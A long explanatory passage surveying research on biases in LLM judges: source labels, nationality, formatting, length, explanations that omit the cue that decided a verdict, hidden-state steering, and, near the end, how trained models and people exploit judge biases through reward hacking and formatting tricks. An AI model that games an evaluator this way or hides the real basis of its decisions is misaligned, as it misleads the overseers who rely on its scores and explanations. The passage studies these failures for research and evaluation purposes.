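Averaged over answers by professionals and GPT-4o, the human label raised trust from 3.67 to 3.80. The actual author made a larger difference, with averages of 3.62 for the professionals and 3.85 for GPT-4o, although the paper describes this effect as the smaller one. People trusted GPT-4o's answers with an AI label slightly more than the professionals' answers with a human label. The participants were laypeople who may have responded to GPT-4o's style, so their ratings don't show that its advice was more accurate.

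Sun and colleagues gave the same task to eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight rated the same text higher when it was labeled human, and the difference was statistically significant for most. Like the human raters, they preferred GPT-4o's answers to the professionals'.

Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when it was "AI", so the AI label may have led them to read more critically. But eye-tracking records only where people looked, not how this affected their ratings.

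Using a label isn't always a mistake. If a reader can't assess an answer directly, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is good once the label is known:

odds(good | label) = odds(good) × P(label | good) / P(label | bad)

If professionals give reliable health advice more often than AI systems do, a human label is more common on good answers than on bad ones, so the fraction is above 1 and the label should raise trust. In the experiment, every answer appeared with both labels, so the fraction was exactly 1 and the label was no evidence of quality, but neither the people nor the judges had this information.

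The experiment therefore shows that judges use the label, but it doesn't show that doing so is always irrational. Relying on the label is still a problem for anyone who wants to know the quality of the text itself. Sun and colleagues warn that transparency rules such as the EU's will put AI labels on more texts, and LLM judges may then underrate accurate advice.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same two preferences among people, who trusted health information more when AI had written it, but also when it carried a human label. *Label Effects* covers only health questions, and the effect could differ elsewhere. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how people and LLMs judge fallacies and found that source cues biased people more than they biased LLMs, so people and LLM judges may share a bias but not to the same degree.

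### The author's nationality

A stated nationality can have a far larger effect on political topics. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and the French model Mistral Large each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from vaccination mandates to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1.

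They rated every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times with one. The stated source was "a person", a person from France, China or the US, an unnamed LLM or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings. For each source c, the bias is the difference between the average rating with that source and the average rating without any:

Bias(c) = x̄(c) − x̄(blind)

When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. When statements were attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek's average fell by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's average fell by 14.22 points and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51 points, but this was not statistically significant.

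DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 out of 100 when its author was labeled "a person" and 0 when the label was "a person from China". Judges often leave source labels out of their explanations, but here DeepSeek cited the label as its reason. It wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China.

Germani and Spitale argue that this happens because the models associate people with their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit it, not because the models are hostile towards Chinese people. They add that the models may have learned this in later training, for example from rewards for repeating official positions on sensitive topics.

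Several results support the idea that the models penalise a mismatch. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author than with the same statements without a source. On environmental topics, attribution to a Chinese author made no visible difference to the ratings. General hostility to Chinese authors would probably have lowered the ratings there too.

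DeepSeek also lowered its rating when the named Chinese source was a language model rather than a person. Grok 2 had written a statement on Taiwan, which DeepSeek rated 50 when no source was given but 0 when the prompt named DeepSeek itself, "a LLM from China", as the author.

It is less clear how far these results apply to judging quality. The prompt asked the models how much they agreed with a text "written by a person from China", which a model might read as asking whether such a person would hold the view. A low rating would then come from misreading the task, and asking how strong the argument is might give different results. The misreading would still cause harm in content moderation, where a Chinese dissident's post could get a lower rating than the same post by someone else.

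Labels attributing a statement to a human or an AI had a tiny effect by comparison. Attributing it to an unnamed LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. However, the models had written the statements themselves and already agreed with nearly all of them. A label could therefore lower agreement a lot but hardly raise it, so the study would have missed most of any tendency to defer to a trusted source.

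## Formatting, lists and length

LLM judges often prefer an answer with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same answer in plain prose. Many also prefer longer answers, but a judge can have one preference without the other. Both affect the verdict most when the answers are about equally good. Recent judges seldom choose a clearly wrong answer because of its formatting.

### One answer in two layouts

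As plain prose, answer A in the bread example might read:

> Cold slows mould but makes bread go stale sooner, so freeze whatever you won't eat within a few days.

With a title, bullets and bold type, it becomes:

> **Storing bread**
>
> - **Fridge:** slows mould but makes bread go stale sooner
> - **Freezer:** best for whatever you won't eat within a few days

The two versions give the same advice but differ in more than layout. The second adds a title and a few words, and it drops the "so" that linked freezing the bread to its reason.

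Chatbots usually format text in markdown, which uses hash signs for headings and asterisks for bold type or bullets. A chat window turns these symbols into layout, but an LLM judge normally receives the symbols themselves and responds to them rather than to the layout.

Testers usually tell a language model to rewrite an answer without changing what it says, then check the result. For *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) read 50 rewritten examples for each new bias they tested and confirmed that the facts were unchanged. A stricter test would keep every word and add only markdown symbols. It would show how judges react to the markdown itself, but not to the changes in wording that usually come with a list.

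### Preferences between equally good answers

Soumik measured the preference directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, each once in markdown and once in prose with the same content. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. The style score is

b = P(judge prefers markdown) − P(judge prefers prose)

A judge that always chose markdown would score 1, one that always chose prose would score −1, and one with no overall preference would score 0.

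| Judge | All questions | Factual | Maths | Coding | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

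The five judges' average preference for markdown was strongest on factual questions (0.76) and almost absent in creative writing (0.06). Each topic score comes from only 20 verdicts, so small differences between topics mean little. Answer order doesn't explain the results, because the scores average over both orders and the same judges hardly favoured either position when comparing identical answers.

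GPT-4o preferred markdown for factual questions and prose for stories. These preferences largely cancel out, leaving a nearly neutral total of 0.10. An evaluation made up mostly of factual questions would therefore be more exposed to GPT-4o's formatting bias than this total suggests.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not hold for models from late 2026. Position bias fell steeply between 2024 and 2026, but that doesn't mean formatting bias has fallen too.

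### What people choose

A preference for markdown could be reasonable if people find it easier to read. To check this, Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 of the answers, shown in random order. The analysis excludes a third person because they picked the first answer every time.

Soumik and the volunteer each chose a version for each pair. Together they chose markdown 57% of the time, one in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

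The gap is even larger for Llama when ties are excluded. The two people declared no ties, but Llama usually declared one when it didn't choose markdown, and it chose prose in only 3% of all pairs. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same as the two people.

The human sample is very small, with only 60 choices from two people who read the same 30 pairs. Its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and even that treats the choices as independent, although both people judged the same pairs. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that neither layout was clearly better, but two readers, one of them the study's author, can't represent readers in general.

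The people saw rendered headings and bold type, while the judges received the raw markdown symbols. Rendering should make the formatting more attractive, yet the people liked markdown less than four of the five judges did, so the difference in display is unlikely to explain the gap.

Soumik warns that formatting could distort model rankings such as AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers. If two models are equally good and only one uses markdown, a judge with a style score of 0.76 will give the model with markdown 88% of the wins, counting a tie as half a win. Soumik extends the warning to Chatbot Arena, where the public votes instead of an LLM judge. If voters resembled the two people in the study, the model with markdown would win 57% of the time, a much smaller advantage that could still decide the order of two closely matched models.

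### Worse answers with better formatting

Formatting does more harm when it makes a judge choose the worse answer. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 304 pairs of answers, using a model to add formatting to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. Each of the 18 judges then got between 12.2% and 61.9% of its originally correct verdicts wrong.

Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, had the lowest figure, and the specialised judge Auto-J had the highest. Reward models ranged from 20.4% to 50.2%. The LLM judges' figures include some changes that would have happened by chance, but the reward models' figures do not.

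Training data may matter more than the underlying model. When the formatting changed, an older Skywork reward model misjudged 46.8% of the cases it had previously judged correctly, and a newer one misjudged 20.4%, though both use Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the newer models' robustness to larger and better-curated preference data.

The benchmark may understate the bias. Its check with Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 196 of the 500 formatting pairs, compared with 103 of the 500 emotional-tone pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown among Soumik's five judges, so the check probably removed many pairs in which formatting would have misled other judges too.

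The rewriting could also overstate the effect of formatting, because some verdicts may have changed in response to a real loss of quality or to new wording. If the better answer was a set of instructions, removing its numbered steps may have made it harder to use. In the paper's example, the formatted answer also gains the words "After careful calculation", which make it sound more thorough.

Formatting had much less effect when one answer contained a clear error. Yin and colleagues took 500 school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They gave the incorrect solutions typeset equations, step headings and labels, and left the correct ones as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%.

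Some of the remaining errors may be arithmetic mistakes that the judges would have made anyway, so formatting can explain at most 2.4, 4.8 and 8.8 wrong verdicts per 100.

A simple model shows how a strong preference between equal answers can coexist with few mistakes on clear errors. Suppose formatting divides the odds that the plain answer wins by a constant k:

odds(plain wins, other answer formatted) = odds(plain wins, both plain) / k

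For two equally good answers, the odds with both in plain text are 1. The style score then gives k, again counting a tie as half a win:

k = (1 + b) / (1 − b)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, b is 0.76 and k is about 7.3. If a plain answer is as good as its rival, formatting the rival cuts the plain answer's chance of winning from 50% to 12%. If the plain answer is clearly better and would win 99% of the time, its chance falls only to 93%. In practice k is not constant, because the preference for markdown varies by topic. But this calculation explains why a judge can do well on a test where the errors are clear and still rank two good models by the layout of their answers.

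### Features that judges like and people don't

Researchers usually choose in advance which biases to test. *Auditing the Judge*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from human preferences instead. Its method, HUB-J, looks for features that explain why people and LLM judges chose different answers. It then takes cases where people and judges agree, changes the answers in a controlled way, and measures how much the judges' decisions shift.

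The second step is necessary because a disagreement doesn't show what caused it. A judge may choose a long list because it is biased toward lists, or because it lacks the information needed to identify the shorter answer as correct. Changing the layout of one answer helps separate these explanations.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a study that drew on 1,830 mismatches between human and model verdicts from five public datasets and compared five features of presentation. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed the most verdicts, 28.6% on average, followed by a focus on implementation (19.6%), a professional tone (15.4%), technical jargon (8.3%) and a narrative structure (7.9%).

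Rewriting answers as lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts, but its style score in Soumik's test was only 0.10. Both results are possible because a reversal rate counts every change, while the style score subtracts preferences for prose from preferences for markdown. A judge that favors lists in some answers and prose in others can have many reversals and a style score near zero.

The rewrites may also have differed, since a "comprehensive" list may cover, or seem to cover, more points than the original, while Soumik's two versions had the same content. Chance probably explains a smaller part of the 39.4%, since GPT-4o changed about 7 or 8% of its verdicts when Ye and colleagues repeated unchanged prompts.

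HUB-J is more likely to find real biases because it starts from human preferences, and a preference that people share with the judge wouldn't explain why they disagree with it. But people might also change their minds after seeing a rewritten answer, so the judge's reversal is clear evidence of bias only if people who see the new version keep their original choice.

### Length without formatting

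Headings and labels add words, and long answers tend to have more of them, so a judge's preference for formatting can look like a preference for length, and vice versa. In JudgeBiasBench, however, judges were often more sensitive to one than to the other. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the worse answer was formatted or lengthened.

| Judge | Formatting | Length |
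|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| Skywork reward model, older | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| GRM reward model | 50.2% | 21.4% |

Formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet about twice as often as length did, while the reverse was true of o4-mini. Six of the seven reward models were more sensitive to formatting than to length. The two tests use different pairs, so small gaps are uninformative, but most gaps in the table are too large for that to matter much.

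Soumik found a similar separation. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for the longer answer was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12, despite its strong preference for markdown.

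Soumik concludes that style bias exceeded length bias in every model, but Llama scored 0.40 for style and 0.44 for length. The length scores are also a little uncertain because, as Soumik explains, some expansions came out shorter than the originals, so the longer answer may not always have been the padded one.

Longer answers can also be better. In another test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that merely preferred long texts would also choose the complete versions, so the result is more informative for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which did not favour padded answers.

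More capable judges seem less biased toward padded answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same generic, harmless text to answers, which made them longer without adding information about the question. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax judges. Greater ability may not be the cause, because the models also differ in other ways, such as their training.

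The direction of length bias has also changed. Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in 500 pairs and, in a separate test, the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the LLM judges of 2026 penalized it. All of them had instructions to ignore length. Correcting for an assumed preference for long answers could therefore make a 2026 judge's verdicts worse.

As with invented citations, some of this penalty may be deserved, because padding wastes the reader's time and can hide the main point. The penalty is too large only if it exceeds what people would give the same padding.

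Some recent models still choose long wrong answers. In Yin and colleagues' length test, which used mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 94.0% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 95.0%, but Gemma 4 26B only 76.4%. Gemma chose correctly 91.2% of the time in the formatting test. The two tests used different datasets, and some of Gemma's errors may have nothing to do with length, but a developer who tested this judge only for formatting could miss a larger problem.

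A direct way to separate the effects of formatting and length is to write four versions of each answer: short and plain, short and formatted, long and plain, long and formatted. Comparing the two short versions shows the effect of formatting, and comparing the two plain versions shows the effect of length. Adding the long, formatted version shows whether the effects interact, for example because a judge gives lower scores to long blocks of prose but not to lists with the same number of words.

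### When structure should count

Layout is part of an answer's quality when it helps the reader use the answer. Numbered steps help someone resetting a router find their place again after looking at the device, and a table makes it easier to compare three phone contracts. Bullets suit an argument less well, because they tend to drop the words that connect one step to the next, and they would spoil most short stories.

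The judges' preferences partly follow this pattern, since most favored markdown more in technical answers than in creative writing. Soumik suggests they may be responding to a real advantage in readability. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 of their verdicts on mathematics, and at least one of those solutions probably read equally well in prose. The human check covered too few pairs to settle this for each topic.

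What the user asks for, or how they will receive the answer, can also determine the right format. If someone asks for a table, a judge should mark down an answer without one. Headings and asterisks are useless when a voice assistant will read the answer aloud.

Where the request leaves the layout open, human preferences provide a rough standard:

excess preference for formatting = b(judge) − b(people)

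On the 30 pairs that people also judged, the human score is 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, which is 0.80 higher. So few people judged the pairs that this comparison is only an illustration. The comparison also assumes that people prefer the layout that serves them best, but they can also mistake a tidy answer for a good one.

A better test would have people use the answers. One group could get the prose version and another the formatted version, and the tester could compare how quickly and accurately each group finds a fact or carries out the steps. If formatting helps, the judge can score it separately from the content, as in Artificial Analysis' test with business documents.

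## What happens inside the judge and what its explanation leaves out

Most LLM judges can explain their verdicts, but in experiments they usually praise the answer's content and leave out the cue that swayed them. In the bread example, a judge that switched to answer B because of the made-up baking handbook would probably praise B's content without mentioning the handbook. Some researchers therefore look for bias in the numbers a model computes before it writes anything.

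### Verdicts that follow a date

Marioriyad and colleagues, who found that gender labels had little effect, also tested labels for date, education and source. For example, one prompt labelled the first answer as dating from 2025 and the second from 1950, and another swapped the dates. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing one answer each time and giving a short reason.

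The verdict shift rate (VSR) measures how much the swap changes the first answer's chance of winning:

VSR = P(first wins | first new, second old) − P(first wins | first old, second new)

The paper's text defines the rate as the share of verdicts that change, but its tables report this net difference. The cue acknowledgment rate (CAR) is the share of explanations that mention the label.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that on factual questions GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled new and 42% when it was labelled old. Yet none of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the date. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

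| Judge | Shift towards "new", factual | Explanations mentioning the date, factual | Shift towards "new", stories | Explanations mentioning the date, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

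The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. Advances in knowledge since 1950 can be a sensible reason to prefer a newer answer, but they are a poor reason to prefer a newer story.

To disclose the date's influence, a judge needs to mention the date only about as often as it decides the verdict. If the date decides 30 verdicts in 100, about 30 explanations should mention it. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date more often than it decided their verdicts on factual questions, but far less often on stories, so a judge that reports a cue in one kind of task may not report it in another.

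Marioriyad and colleagues also report an order of preference among source labels: expert, human, AI, unknown. The preference for human over AI labels is the best supported, and it shifted verdicts on stories by 7 to 45 points across the six judges. The rest of the order is less certain. The expert label appears only in GPT-4o's results on factual questions, where it is compared with "unknown" rather than "human". It shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points, while the human label shifted them by 7. The preference for AI over unknown sources was only 2 to 5 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The judges' explanations almost never mentioned the source.

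### Reasoning before the decision

In these tests the judge gave its verdict before its reason. A language model writes text in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the verdict. The prompt for factual questions also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which encouraged it to give those as reasons.

Models that reason before deciding can also fail to mention a cue that affects their decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university admissions. They changed one feature of an application at a time and examined the reasoning in cases where the decision changed. They counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of those cases.

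Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive obstacle in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

On loan decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unmentioned biases in QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, as in a related model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models. Its responses mentioned one race-related feature 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

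### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

A judge's explanation can also mention a cue that has little effect on its verdict. In tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, 46% of Qwen3 235B's explanations on factual questions mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Some of Grok's explanations mentioned an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant to the loan.

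*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how often models acknowledge biasing cues in their reasoning, warns that a mention may only reflect a cautious style and doesn't show that the written reasoning caused the answer. The study's automatic check for mentions agreed with human labels in 49 of 50 cases, so detecting a mention is much easier than interpreting it.

Reading explanations therefore can't replace perturbation tests. Searching the explanations for mentions of the labels would have missed the date's influence on GPT-4o and raised a false alarm about ethnicity for Qwen.

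### Explanations that change with the label

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels change a judge's explanation even when the verdict stays the same. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared summaries of the same document under five conditions:

- no labels
- labels naming a language model and an older summarising program as the sources
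- the same labels swapped
- a credible-looking badge with no useful information
- swapped labels, followed by the correct ones

The study calls its approach causal because the summaries stay fixed while the labels change. In most tests, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won.

The explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report a drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, these values would mean the old and new explanations were closer to opposite than to unrelated in meaning, which is implausible for two texts defending the same verdict. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. In either case, a change in wording doesn't prove that the judge's reasons changed.

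A second measure is whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the label it is expected to favour than to a description of the opposite label. Mistral-7B had the highest score, about 0.43, while explanations unrelated to either label should average about 0.5. The scores therefore aren't clear evidence that the explanations followed the labels.

When Tapwal and colleagues corrected the swapped labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Asking the judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly lowered that rate. It fell to between 5% and 22% when they first had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The study reports no confidence intervals. It also did not test how often judges change their verdicts when asked again without new information, so some of the changes may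 be a response to being asked twice.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) makes that plausible. When Wu pressed judges to abandon a verdict they had just given, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Wu also calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it only 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasons were still in the conversation, but 51.7% of the time when it had given only a letter. It apparently identified its earlier preference by rereading its own text.

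People also defend choices they didn't make. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. The participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. In an older experiment that Wu describes, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason.

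### Bad labels and good labels

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias inside the model. They first measured how seven cues changed the scores of seven judges. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and, for every cue, made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer. One unfavourable version, for example, included a note that only 19% of reviewers had rated the answer highly. Each judge scored every version separately, on a scale of 1 to 10.

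Unfavourable cues lowered the average score of all seven judges, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and these averages exclude two favourable cues that lowered scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered the average from 5.84 to 5.38, while a note that most disliked it lowered it to 4.28. Only a claim that the answer had been carefully revised clearly raised scores, to 6.61.

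A ceiling on scores doesn't explain this difference, because the strict prompt kept the original averages between 5 and 6. But the favourable and unfavourable cues may not have been equally strong. One pair described the author as an "LGBTQ+ advocate" or a "known extremist", and "known extremist" is much more negative than "LGBTQ+ advocate" is positive.

Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare answers with and without several of these cues, and the participants rated the two versions almost equal. However, they saw both versions together and could tell that the main text was nearly or exactly the same. A person who saw only the version with the bad reviews might have marked it down too.

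Asking for reasoning before the score made little difference. Under the strict prompt, unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 points with reasoning and 0.36 without it.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or word fragment. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The model uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to produce the first part of its reply, which here is the score.

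A direction is a pattern of change in these numbers. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the bread answer produced (2, 1) without a note and (2, 4) with a note about bad reviews. Only the second number changes, so the direction is (0, 1). If the note also raises only the second number for answers about pens and birds, the direction reflects something about the note rather than the topic.

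Xu and colleagues looked for such directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. They selected answers whose score changed by at least two points when a cue was added, and recorded the hidden states with and without the cue. They used some methods that summarised the differences between the two states, for example by averaging them, and others that computed the boundary that best separated clean inputs from strongly affected ones. The two types of method gave similar but not identical directions.

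Describing the shift in hidden states as a single direction is a simplification. For the five cues analysed in Llama, the main direction explained 39% to 47% of the variation in that shift, and five directions together explained 83% to 89%.

### Adding and subtracting the bias

If a direction only accompanies biased scores, changing the hidden state along it should have little effect on the score. To test this, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden state at one layer and let the rest of the model run as usual:

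h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the direction and α is the strength of the change. In this method, called steering, a positive α adds the bias to a clean answer and a negative α subtracts it from an answer with a cue. As a control, they added random directions of the same strength and directions taken from other cues.

The table gives the results for Llama. The first three columns of figures show how many points, on average, steering shifted the scores of clean answers. The last column shows how much of the gap between biased and original scores closed when the direction was subtracted.

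| Unfavourable cue | Own direction added | Another cue's direction added | Random direction added | Gap closed by subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Unreviewed AI text | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 52% |

The cue's own direction had 6 to 11 times the effect of a random direction, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the change in scores. Another cue's direction had an effect between the two, which suggests that the cues share part of their internal pattern.

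Adding the direction changed scores about twice as much as writing the cue into the answer did, partly because Xu and colleagues chose the strength that moved scores furthest within certain limits, rather than the one that best matched the cue. Subtracting the direction closed only 45% to 54% of the gap on answers that hadn't been used to find it. Having a language model rewrite the answer to remove the cue closed even less, 9% to 15%.

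### What steering proves

The experiment shows that changing the hidden state along these directions is enough to change the score, but not that a written cue normally affects the score by the same route. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that testing whether it does would require tracing how the cue's effect passes through the model.

The directions might also represent something broader than bias, such as "this answer is poor". A judge could treat bad reviews as evidence of low quality and lower the score the same way it would for a real mistake. The random directions don't rule this out, and neither do the directions from other unfavourable cues, since those cues also suggest a poor answer. A stronger control would use a direction taken from answers that really are worse. If that direction had the same effect, subtracting the "bias" might also make the judge more lenient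 towards real errors.

Research on a different bias, self-preference, gives some reason for this concern. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to use steering to stop judges from unfairly favouring their own answers. Steering reduced this unfair preference by up to 97%, but its effects were unstable when the judge's own answer deserved to win. The researchers conclude that self-preference probably involves several directions or a more complicated pattern.

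### Predicting an unfair score

Xu and colleagues also used hidden states to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower a score by at least one point. Their simplest predictor measures how far the hidden state lies along the bias directions at each layer and combines the results into a risk score.

They evaluated it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unfair case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen fair one, counting ties as half:

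AUC = P(risk of unfair case > risk of fair case) + ½ P(the two risks are equal)

Suppose two unfair cases have risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and two fair cases have risks of 0.5 and 0.2. The unfair case has the higher risk in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

On three benchmarks left out of its training, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o mini, which estimated the risk by reading the answer, scored 0.62 on those benchmarks and 0.63 on the whole test set. A more complex predictor based on hidden states did better on familiar benchmarks but reached only 0.75 on the new ones.

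The test gives the hidden-state predictor an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of examples of this judge's scores and GPT-4o mini wasn't. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison, and it might do well just by recognising the notes about bad reviews. The three benchmarks contained new questions but the same seven kinds of cue, so the result doesn't show that the predictor would detect a new kind of bias.

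Steering and prediction require access to a model's hidden states, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o mini. Xu and colleagues could therefore test only how cues changed those models' scores. They also didn't examine the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. For closed judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the developers, or people they give access to, could run these experiments.

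## How people and trained models exploit the biases

People can exploit a judge's bias when its score decides something they want, such as a place on a leaderboard or a job interview. They add a cue that the judge favors to raise their score. A model trained on the judge's scores can learn to do the same without anyone intending it, because training makes whatever the judge scores highly more common.

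### How a weaker answer overtakes a better one

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

In the bread example, suppose the correct answer A has a quality of 7 out of 10, and answer B, which wrongly recommends the fridge, has a quality of 6. The judge adds 1.5 points for headings and bold type, and there is no noise.

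| Answer | Quality | Formatting bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B, plain | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, formatted | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| A, formatted | 7 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Formatting puts B ahead of the plain version of A, although B's advice is still wrong. The weaker answer wins whenever the bonus for formatting is larger than the gap in quality. If A's author adds headings too, A leads again, but anyone who writes plain prose is now at a disadvantage, so writers have a reason to use headings even when they don't help the reader.

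The cues that raise a score vary by judge. LLM judges in 2026 tend to penalise invented citations and padding, so citing a made-up handbook in B would probably lower its score.

### Formatting on leaderboards

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had judges compare answers that were identical except for one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis about 87% of the time and the version with a link just as often, counting each tie as half a win. In existing preference data that the researchers analysed, people showed neither preference. A developer could therefore get a higher rank from GPT-4 by adding emojis and links that users don't prefer.

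Zhang and colleagues also ranked well-known models with an ordinary reward model, and again with one they had corrected for its preference for bold type and lists. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. A model can pick up a habit of writing lists from its training data, so these changes don't show that anyone gamed the first ranking. But a developer could easily have gamed it by training a model to use more bold type and lists.

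### Biases and planted instructions

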